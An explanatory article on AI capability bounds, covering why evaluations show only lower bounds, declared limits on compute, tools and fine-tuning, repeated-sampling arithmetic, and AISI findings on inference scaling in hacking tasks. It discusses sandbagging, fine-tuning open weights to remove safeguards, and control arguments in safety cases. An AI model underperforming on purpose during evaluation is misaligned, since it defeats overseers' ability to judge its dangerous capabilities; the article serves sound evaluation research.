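# AI capability bounds under stated limits on compute, tools, fine-tuning and time

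## What is an AI capability bound, and who relies on one?

An AI capability bound is a claim that an AI model's performance on some task will not exceed a stated level. Examples are "this model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen" and "this model will solve at most one in twenty of these hacking exercises". AI companies rely on such claims when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

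What a model achieves depends on what people give it to work with as well as on the model itself, although a bound reads like a statement about the model alone. In one published evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on a set of software-exploitation tests. It scored 1.00 when Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, gave it a debugger, other tools and ten attempts.

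### Models, tokens and tools

Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of text and other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect one another. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

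A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each token requires computation. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, and researchers usually count it in tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on a task. The count can include much more than the visible answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts the text the model reads, its reasoning and the text it writes.

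That reasoning is fairly new. For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly by making training runs larger. More recently, they have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle whose answer is coffee beans. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and justifies it for every line of the riddle. A reasoning system considers a pencil and a candle before answering correctly. A reasoning model can use a larger budget to try another approach or revisit a mistake, but Bengio and colleagues note that chains of thought are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive.

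A model on its own only outputs tokens. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In this loop, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. When the input becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold may replace the older parts with a summary so that work can continue. Internet access and the ability to run code are affordances, which are resources or opportunities for acting on the world that somebody has given the system.

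Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's weights, by training it a little more on extra data to specialise it or make it more useful in general. This can cost very little compared with the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers use the word elicitation for the whole effort to get the best performance from a model, whether by prompting, scaffolding, more compute or fine-tuning.

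Who can give a model more compute, add tools or fine-tune it depends on how the developer releases it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can cap tokens, choose the tools, refuse fine-tuning and close accounts. With an open-weights model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

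### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The evaluator chooses tasks, fixes the prompt, tools and token budget, runs the model (preferably several times) and scores the results. The score measures performance, but people want to know about competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws that distinction and borrows a definition of capability from philosophy: a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This definition is hard to apply because a model might "try" in a vast number of ways, and an evaluator sees only the few that someone set up.

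One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, unless the model saw the answers in its training data or exploited a loophole in the scoring, since neither demonstrates the skill being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider this kind of demonstration the firmest result an evaluation can provide. They also doubt how well a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

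Failures are much harder to interpret, because inability is only one possible cause. The model may instead have run out of tokens, lacked a tool that any competent human would have used, or refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. The expert baseline was 80%, and the model scored 63%. However, it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's knowledge could therefore be above or below the expert baseline, though the raw score alone would have suggested that it was well below.

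Chance matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time. Sixty attempts in a row will then all fail in about 55% of cases, and an evaluator could easily write "cannot do it". The usual measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a user who can afford 300 attempts at that same task has roughly a 95% chance of at least one success. If the user can recognise the success when it comes, the other 299 failures may not matter much.

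A harder problem is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behaviour alone cannot rule this out. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Pushing the model harder does not help, though an evaluator that can make finer distinctions might. On this account, anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated.

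Test results can therefore support claims of quite different strength:

- **Lower bound:** "it did at least this". One genuine success establishes it.
- **Central estimate:** "it will probably do about this". If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, an evaluator can expect something near 60% on further questions drawn from the same set. Another common example is the task time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.
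- **Upper bound:** "it will not do more than this". This is the capability bound.

An upper bound on a model's capability is much harder to prove than a lower bound. A single demonstration can prove a lower bound, which is a claim that some way of using the model reaches a given level. An upper bound is a claim that no way of using the model exceeds that level, including with prompts nobody has written and scaffolds nobody has built. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited the best a model can do.

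That seems right as a claim about proof, but it is less convincing as a claim about evidence, because some failures are stronger evidence than others. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats it as strong evidence of inability when a model still fails a task after fine-tuning on worked examples of it, at least for the strategies that the examples contain. A failure on a single prompt with no tools is much weaker evidence. Barnett and Thiergart concede that where the worry is human misuse, evaluators need to bound only what people could get out of the model, which may be less than everything it could do. Evaluators must still be better at elicitation than the attackers are.

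### Why safety decisions need the upper bound

To justify releasing a model without special safeguards, a company has to believe that the model's dangerous capabilities will not exceed some tolerable level. A lower bound shows that safeguards are needed if the model has already demonstrated a dangerous skill, but it doesn't limit how much more other users could get the model to do. A central estimate has a similar gap, since a typical user's results are weak evidence of what the best-equipped user could achieve.

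OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a decision that depended on a capability bound. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It acted on preliminary results, when it could no longer credibly claim that Astra was below the Critical level but had not yet concluded that Astra had reached it. By the release in September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical level.

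Critical is an example of a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer names in advance as calling for extra precautions. Such thresholds are the core of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind maps each threshold to a measurable score on a set of tests, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The company would typically use a result below that score to argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are required. This argument claims an upper bound on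 the model's ability, based on a test result that directly gives only a lower bound.

OpenAI writes in its system card for Astra that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more than its testers saw. In the same part of the card, OpenAI reports that Astra passed none of four tests tied to the Critical level for biology, and concludes that it need not treat the model as Critical in that field. That decision may well be correct, but it requires an assumption about how much further elicitation could add, which the four test results don't provide.

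Safety cases can also rely on bounds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Engineers in several older industries already write them. An inability argument is the part of a safety case that tries to show a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Clymer and colleagues require that the system be incapable of causing a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. They contrast this with a control argument, which can hold even if the system has the dangerous ability, because it relies on monitoring or other restrictions to stop the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will probably rest on inability, and that this will change as models cross successive dangerous thresholds. That change has already happened in cybersecurity,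 where Astra has crossed the Critical threshold. In other areas, such as the upper levels of biological risk, developers still rely on inability arguments.

### Bounds with conditions attached

If performance depends on compute, tools and training, then a bare claim that "the model cannot do X" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. The central claim in this debate is that a capability bound is meaningful only relative to declared limits on inference compute, tools, fine-tuning access and time, which together make up the declared envelope. For example, a developer might claim that a model with at most ten million tokens per attempt, a command line, no internet connection and no further fine-tuning will complete a given attack in no more than 5% of attempts. The developer would also state how much calendar time the bound holds for, such as six months, which is called the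 validity period. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests treating assessment results as valid for a limited time, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

Testers of reasoning models have no obvious amount of compute at which to stop. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual published limits. They plotted performance against the compute allowed to get a capability curve. They point out that if the curve is still rising at the largest amount of compute tested, the test has measured only part of what the model can achieve under that set-up. The tester can still declare a bound there, but a user with a bigger compute budget can exceed it.

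The other difficulty is that a developer cannot always enforce the limits. A company that hosts its model can try to enforce a token cap or a ban on fine-tuning, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can then switch off any external safety tools and train in abilities that the developer left out, while copies spread and cannot be recalled. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Theft has much the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart observe that leaked weights, like open ones, put attackers in essentially the same position as the evaluators. In either case, the stated limits describe how the developer ran its tests, but nothing obliges anyone else to keep to them.

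## Why does a bound need stated conditions, and which ones?

People usually say what someone can do without listing the conditions, because their listeners can guess them. Guesses about the conditions for AI models differ a great deal. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin try to spell the conditions out. They define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

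Their running example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Anyone who tests him has to decide how bright the room is, how long he can look at each vase and whether he can pick it up. If Kevin fails after a glance in poor light, he may still have the skill. For a language model, meaning only the trained network, the corresponding conditions include the prompt, the rule for choosing each next token from the model's scores, and any scaffold.

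In the technical sense used here, a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't assume that the model has intentions. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57. A tester can check whether it added the numbers by changing 23 to 24. If the model still answers 57, it was following the instruction, and its earlier correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

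Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. This part of the definition matters more for capability bounds, because an evaluator would have to rule out every set of conditions to show that a model lacks the capability. Harding and Sharadin also describe a narrower kind of ability, specific to one deployment, for which the evaluator holds fixed whatever users cannot change. On a chatbot website, that usually leaves only the prompt to vary. If the website had a perfect filter that blocked every harmful answer, the model would keep its general ability to produce them but lack the ability in that deployment.

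Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, sort capabilities by the affordances they depend on:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, though nobody can talk to it until someone loads it.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system with the skill to browse the web cannot do so in a context where it has no internet connection.
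- **Reachable capabilities** also include what the system could do after using its present affordances to get more. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it could find a calculator.

A developer who writes "the model cannot do X" could be referring to its absolute, contextual or reachable capabilities. A bound on absolute capabilities would have to cover every tool that anybody might supply. A bound on contextual capabilities is much easier to test, but it could become false within minutes if the system can download what it lacks. Reachable capabilities therefore seem the right target for most safety decisions. A developer who allows internet access has to treat the tools on the internet as part of the bound's conditions.

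### The sampling argument

Even when the tools stay the same, the number of attempts can determine whether a claim of inability is true. The pass@k formula gives the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of success on each attempt. If a model succeeds once in ten thousand attempts on average (p = 0.0001), an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing only failures. A user who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and the chance reaches 99% by about 46,000 attempts. With no limit on attempts, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% for any p above zero.

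The same arithmetic means that it takes many attempts to show inability. To show with 95% confidence that a user with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 58,000 attempts without a single success. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss the underlying problem, which is that an evaluator cannot directly measure a success rate smaller than one divided by the number of samples. They instead fit a distribution to the success rates across many problems and use it to estimate the rates for the hardest ones. This is more useful for forecasting an average than for assessing one dangerous task that the model has never completed.

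The sampling argument has its own conditions, and real tasks often violate them. To begin with, someone has to recognise the correct answer among the failures. This is easy for a password, which either works or doesn't. For a proposed change to a virus, checking a single answer could require laboratory work. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Let the checker accept correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and let the user choose at random among the accepted answers. As attempts increase, the chance of ending up with a correct answer levels off at

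tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Keep p at 0.0001 and suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and only one wrong answer in a thousand. The limit is then about 9%, however many attempts the user buys. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found this kind of gap in practice. The share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95%, while every method of picking out an answer stopped improving before 100 samples.

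The user also has to be able to start again from the same position. A failed attack on a live network may alert its defenders, and a failed experiment uses up materials. Even when the user can restart without such problems, they lose whatever the last attempt achieved. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model's work persists from step to step, as it does in a codebase.

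Another mistake is to put an average success rate into the formula. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model from Meta, succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the success rates measured on the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Schaeffer and colleagues show that, in general, the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate falls more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates.

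Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the user. A model that reads its earlier failures, or a user who changes the prompt after each one, may succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the checker is reliable and restarting carries no penalty, the success rate from repeating the task without using earlier results is a minimum for what k attempts can achieve.

Finally, p has to be large enough to matter. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit. But if its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance of one particular 100-token text is one in 10^500, and no computer could make that many attempts. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even UNIFORM "can" do everything, so a claim about what is possible on an unlimited budget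 is useless for safety decisions.

Missing information can also limit a system. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves that if two equally likely situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, it will be right at most half the time, however long it reasons. A tool that distinguishes the two situations can remove that limit.

A model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts does not succeed reliably, so it lacks the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition. But a person who runs the model 46,000 times and has a good checker can still complete the task. The two philosophers account for this by separating claims about models from claims about users. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create malware itself. Misuse depends on what the user can do, so a capability bound has to cover the model together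 with whatever the user brings to it.

### Defining a conditional bound

Let E be a declared envelope. A strategy is any complete way of using the model on a task, including the prompts, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the method of choosing an answer, any fine-tuning and any human help. Let V(σ) be the average score that a strategy σ would achieve over many runs. Then

C(E) = the highest V(σ) that any strategy σ within E could reach

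If there is no single best strategy, C(E) is the lowest level that no strategy exceeds. A conditional bound is the claim that C(E) ≤ b for some stated level b.

If a developer relaxes one of the limits, every strategy that was possible before is still possible, so C(E) cannot fall as the envelope widens. Extra compute sometimes makes a particular strategy worse, for example when a model revises a correct answer into a wrong one, but this does not lower C(E) because the user can leave the extra compute unused.

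Testers try only some of the strategies within E, so the best score they find is a lower bound on C(E), unless luck in a small number of runs inflates it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" for the best an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures, but any demonstrated result is still a lower bound on C(E).

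Other formal work has much the same structure. Liu starts with everything a system could do given its information and tools, then keeps only what fits within a declared budget of tokens, waiting time, memory, energy or tool calls. A new system can therefore have more potential than its predecessor and still perform worse at the same budget. In a toy example, the new system has enough information to answer perfectly, but within the allowed budget it can only carry out a rule that is always wrong. A low score at that budget would be a poor guide to what the system could do with a larger one.

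Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, asks the reverse question of how little work a system needs to reach a given level of performance. One successful run proves that the least work is no more than that run used. To prove that the task needs a minimum amount of work, a researcher has to show that every successful run the conditions allow uses at least that much. A claim such as "this attack would take at least a billion tokens" is therefore as hard to establish as a claim that the model cannot do it with fewer.

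Stating E makes the claim specific enough for two people to disagree about the same thing and for a demonstration to refute it, but it provides no evidence that the claim is true. A developer can make a bound safe from refutation by choosing a tiny envelope, such as ten tokens and no tools, but the bound then covers hardly any of the ways people will use the model.

### What the envelope has to specify

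*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* lists the background conditions of a test: the means of access to the model, its settings, its tools, its inference budget and, where relevant, the hardware. A bound needs a longer list because it covers other people's use of the model as well as the evaluator's. For a bound on hacking ability, a full statement might look like this invented example:

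| Part of the envelope | Example of a stated limit |
|---|---|
| Inference compute | 10 million tokens per attempt, counting all that the model reads and writes |
| Attempts and feedback | 20 attempts; the user learns only whether each one worked |
| Tools | A command line and standard debugging software, with no internet connection |
| Fine-tuning access | None |
| Actor skill | One programmer with no security experience |
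| Working time | Two weeks |
| Validity period | Six months |

Tokens are the easiest unit of inference compute to count, but a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. Sunehag treats both tokens and money as proxies whose relation to the work done depends on how the system is built. Iyengar compares several ways of counting a token according to the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. If one model has 100 times as many parameters as another, each of its tokens counts 100 times as much under a rule based on computation, about 25 times as much under one that imitates commercial prices, and 10 times as much under one that imitates waiting time. A cap on tokens, operations, money or hours can therefore leave the other quantities almost unlimited.

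McFadyen and colleagues found that published tests set limits in tokens, turns or elapsed hours, and had to convert them to compare budgets. For two programming benchmarks, they estimated the conversion from the number of tokens their own runs had used when the published limit would have stopped them. A developer also has to state which models' tokens count. If a bound covers only the main model's tokens, a user can stay within it while using a large number of tokens on a second model that checks the answers.

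The number of attempts should have its own limit. Suppose a developer claims that a model completes an attack in at most 5% of attempts. At a 5% success rate, a user has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 60. The developer should either cap the number of attempts or state the bound for the whole series.

Single-attempt tests can also mislead about whether a model has become more or less capable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for answers that an automatic checker accepts. It warns that success on one attempt and success within 256 attempts can move in opposite directions. A developer could see the single-attempt success rate fall after an update while the 256-attempt rate rises, and the 256-attempt rate matters more to a persistent attacker.

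Feedback between attempts matters because it helps the user or the model decide when to stop and when to try something else. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests in two versions, each allowing up to 999 submissions. One version confirmed only that the model's answer had been saved, while the other also showed whether it was correct or gave a partial score. A bound for hacking should probably assume the version with more feedback, since an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked. Someone following instructions for a biological weapon may get no such feedback for weeks.

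A list of tools is incomplete without permissions, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define as the authorisations a system has to use its affordances. For example, an agent connected to a company database might have permission to read records but not to change them. Reference material also belongs on the list. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no hacking skill of its own that might gain some if its prompt contained the manual for hacking software.

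In Liu's account, extra compute lets a system do more of what its information and tools already make possible, while new information or tools can change what is possible. A tester who plots performance against tokens and extends the line is therefore estimating the effect of more tokens with the same tools, and can't tell from the line how adding a debugger would affect performance.

A bound on a model covers fine-tuned copies only if the developer includes fine-tuning in the stated conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned copy is, strictly speaking, a different model. A developer who includes fine-tuning should also state how much data and computation it may use, because "some fine-tuning" could mean an afternoon's work or a large research project.

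The skill of the person using the model can replace a great deal of compute. Sunehag gives the example of a procedure that searches for a particular string of binary digits by testing candidates in order, which in the worst case means testing all of them. Each correct digit supplied at the start halves that number. For a 20-digit string, the worst case is 1,048,576 tests with no hint and 1,024 with a ten-digit hint. Real expertise is less tidy, but an expert who could rule out half the remaining options at each of ten steps would reduce the search by the same factor of about a thousand. People can also help an agent past obstacles that have little to do with its skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* mentions refusals, infrastructure failures and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

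A developer therefore has to say which actors the bound covers. One company says in its safety framework that the resources for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this line with some approval, but asks for more detail on the resources the company assumes those actors have and how much compute it uses for fine-tuning. Without that detail, an outsider cannot tell whether the company tested for a student with a laptop or a well-funded criminal group.

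One of the stated limits is working time, which is how long the user and the model have to finish the task. It constrains work that has to happen in sequence, because a user who can afford to run a thousand copies of a model at once cannot always divide the job among them. It also limits the human work of building a scaffold or collecting data for fine-tuning.

The validity period limits which strategies a bound has to cover. C(E), as defined above, includes every strategy within the limits, even those nobody has discovered. A bound on all of them would never go out of date, but no tester could come close to supporting it. Stating the actor's skill and a validity period narrows the claim to strategies that the specified people could find and carry out before a certain date. Testers have a better chance of supporting this narrower claim, though it expires as people learn to get more from the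 model.

### Can testing support a conditional bound?

Stating limits does not by itself answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection to upper bounds, because a tester who caps a model at ten million tokens still cannot try every way of using them. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model can learn from material in its input while it works. It might be partly competent at each component of a dangerous task and learn the rest while doing it, so failing narrow tests of the components would not rule out success on the whole.

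The more modest version of the claim can still be defended, because testers only have to do at least as well as the people the bound covers, not find the best strategy that exists. The test team acts as a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as capable as the attacker it represents. For example, a developer worried about lone attackers with little training could pay a hundred specialists to attack full time, with a larger token budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If they all fail, a lone amateur will probably fail too. To judge the result, an outsider has to compare the skill and resources of two groups of people, which is much easier than surveying all possible strategies. The comparison holds only while the conditions of use stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test when those conditions change.

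For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), suggests that a developer might secure the advantage by giving evaluators fine-tuning access and models without safety training, while giving the public only a monitored interface. They object mostly to current practice, and consider it extremely likely that today's evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out what the model can do. They expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not nation states. Because nation states' abilities are classified, a developer cannot easily tell what its evaluators would have to match.

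The disagreement is therefore narrower than the phrase "cannot establish upper bounds" suggests. For a hosted model and an attacker with modest means, a strong test team looks like a reasonable stand-in, and its failure to elicit a capability is evidence for the bound. For open weights, the team would have to stand in for everyone who might work on the model in the coming years, which no team a company could hire can do. Bounds are even harder to establish for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, because the testers have no human attacker to match. The method also assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform during testing, which behavioural tests alone cannot guarantee, according to *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

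Even an excellent team can choose the wrong test. Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a proxy task is evidence of safety only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the proxy is weak evidence. They want regulators to require developers to publish such assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts, and they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. Stopping development is a severe remedy, particularly as they believe developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions. The requirement to publish is easier to defend, because outsiders can't check the bound without knowing the assumed attacker, budget and tools.

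Extra compute is the easiest advantage for a test team to gain over an attacker. A developer that expects attackers to spend $10,000 on a task can spend $100,000 on it and measure how much the score changes.

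## How much does measured capability rise with inference compute?

Using ten times as many tokens can raise a model's success rate by ten percentage points or more on some kinds of task, but adds almost nothing on others. Most of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in 2026 ran tests with much larger token budgets than usual.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

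McFadyen and colleagues made the widest comparison. They report results for twelve models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), although only two models were tested on all seven. In the main experiment, they tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of programming tasks in real codebases, FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of specialist questions from many academic fields. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a judge model grades against criteria that doctors wrote. The other two benchmarks test hacking, and AISI had already collected those results, at budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens.

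In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task with feedback on its answers and five without. The scaffold summarised older text (context compaction) once the input passed 130,000 tokens. Models could resubmit, but if one gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, a judge model could end the attempt. McFadyen and colleagues avoided tuning the scaffold to any one benchmark, so a user who puts more effort into the scaffold could get better results.

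To draw a capability curve, they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when the model first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is then

S(t) = (attempts with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all attempts)

HealthBench gives partial marks, so its curve follows the best score so far. Curves of this kind cannot fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A user who has to take the model's final answer will do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro.

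The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the top of the range used in published evaluations to the largest budget tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
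|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's raw gain was small, but its budget rose by only 37%. That is roughly nine points per tenfold increase in budget, a faster rate than on Humanity's Last Exam, though the estimate is uncertain because it comes from such a narrow range of budgets. HealthBench scores rose by only a third of a point with more than 600 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the judge model may not reward better answers, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

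The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points, almost as large as the gains. Only twelve problems came from FrontierMath, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. These averages therefore don't reliably predict how much a particular model would gain.

### Reconciling two figures for software tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports much smaller gains on them, of 1.3 and 0.3 points respectively.

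Both can be right because they start from different token budgets. Published evaluations of TerminalBench stop at about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, depending on the task's time limit, and those of SWE-Bench Pro stop at about 0.5 to 16 million. AISI's post measures gains from near the bottom of these ranges, while the paper measures them from the top, after models have made most of their gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two measurements don't overlap, since the post stops at 10 million tokens and the paper starts at 16 million. AISI also doesn't say whether its 25% is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase. A model that scored 40% at the lower budget would reach 65% in the first case and 50% in the second.

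The gain that matters to a developer is the gain beyond the budget used in its own tests. A test of programming ability that stopped at 1 million tokens would probably have missed much of the gain, while one that stopped at 16 million would have missed little with this scaffold. Outsiders often can't tell how large a budget a test used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, and 42 gave no token budget.

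### Hacking tasks

The evidence that large budgets raise capability is strongest for hacking, where developers also make safety decisions. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking skills. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the scaffold's loop. Many earlier models had gained little from such budgets because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

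AISI found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget B:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of points, b. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

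At the 50-million-token limit, a single attempt in AISI's tests cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that. Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat many tasks several times to measure a success rate.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, because few attempts succeed on a small budget, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that are already hopeless. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for an attacker with many interchangeable targets. An attacker determined to break into one particular network would keep spending beyond it, so a developer who tests only up to that budget may understate what that attacker could do.

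AISI's longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In *The Last Ones*, a model starts with a foothold in a small company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

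Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. If the 59% applied to Opus 4.6, its average would have reached about 15.6 steps at 100 million tokens. The best run completed 22 steps, which Folkerts and colleagues equate to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. On the industrial range, no run completed more than 3 of the 7 steps.

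Within about three months, two newer models had finished *The Last Ones*. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested weeks before, had not completed it.

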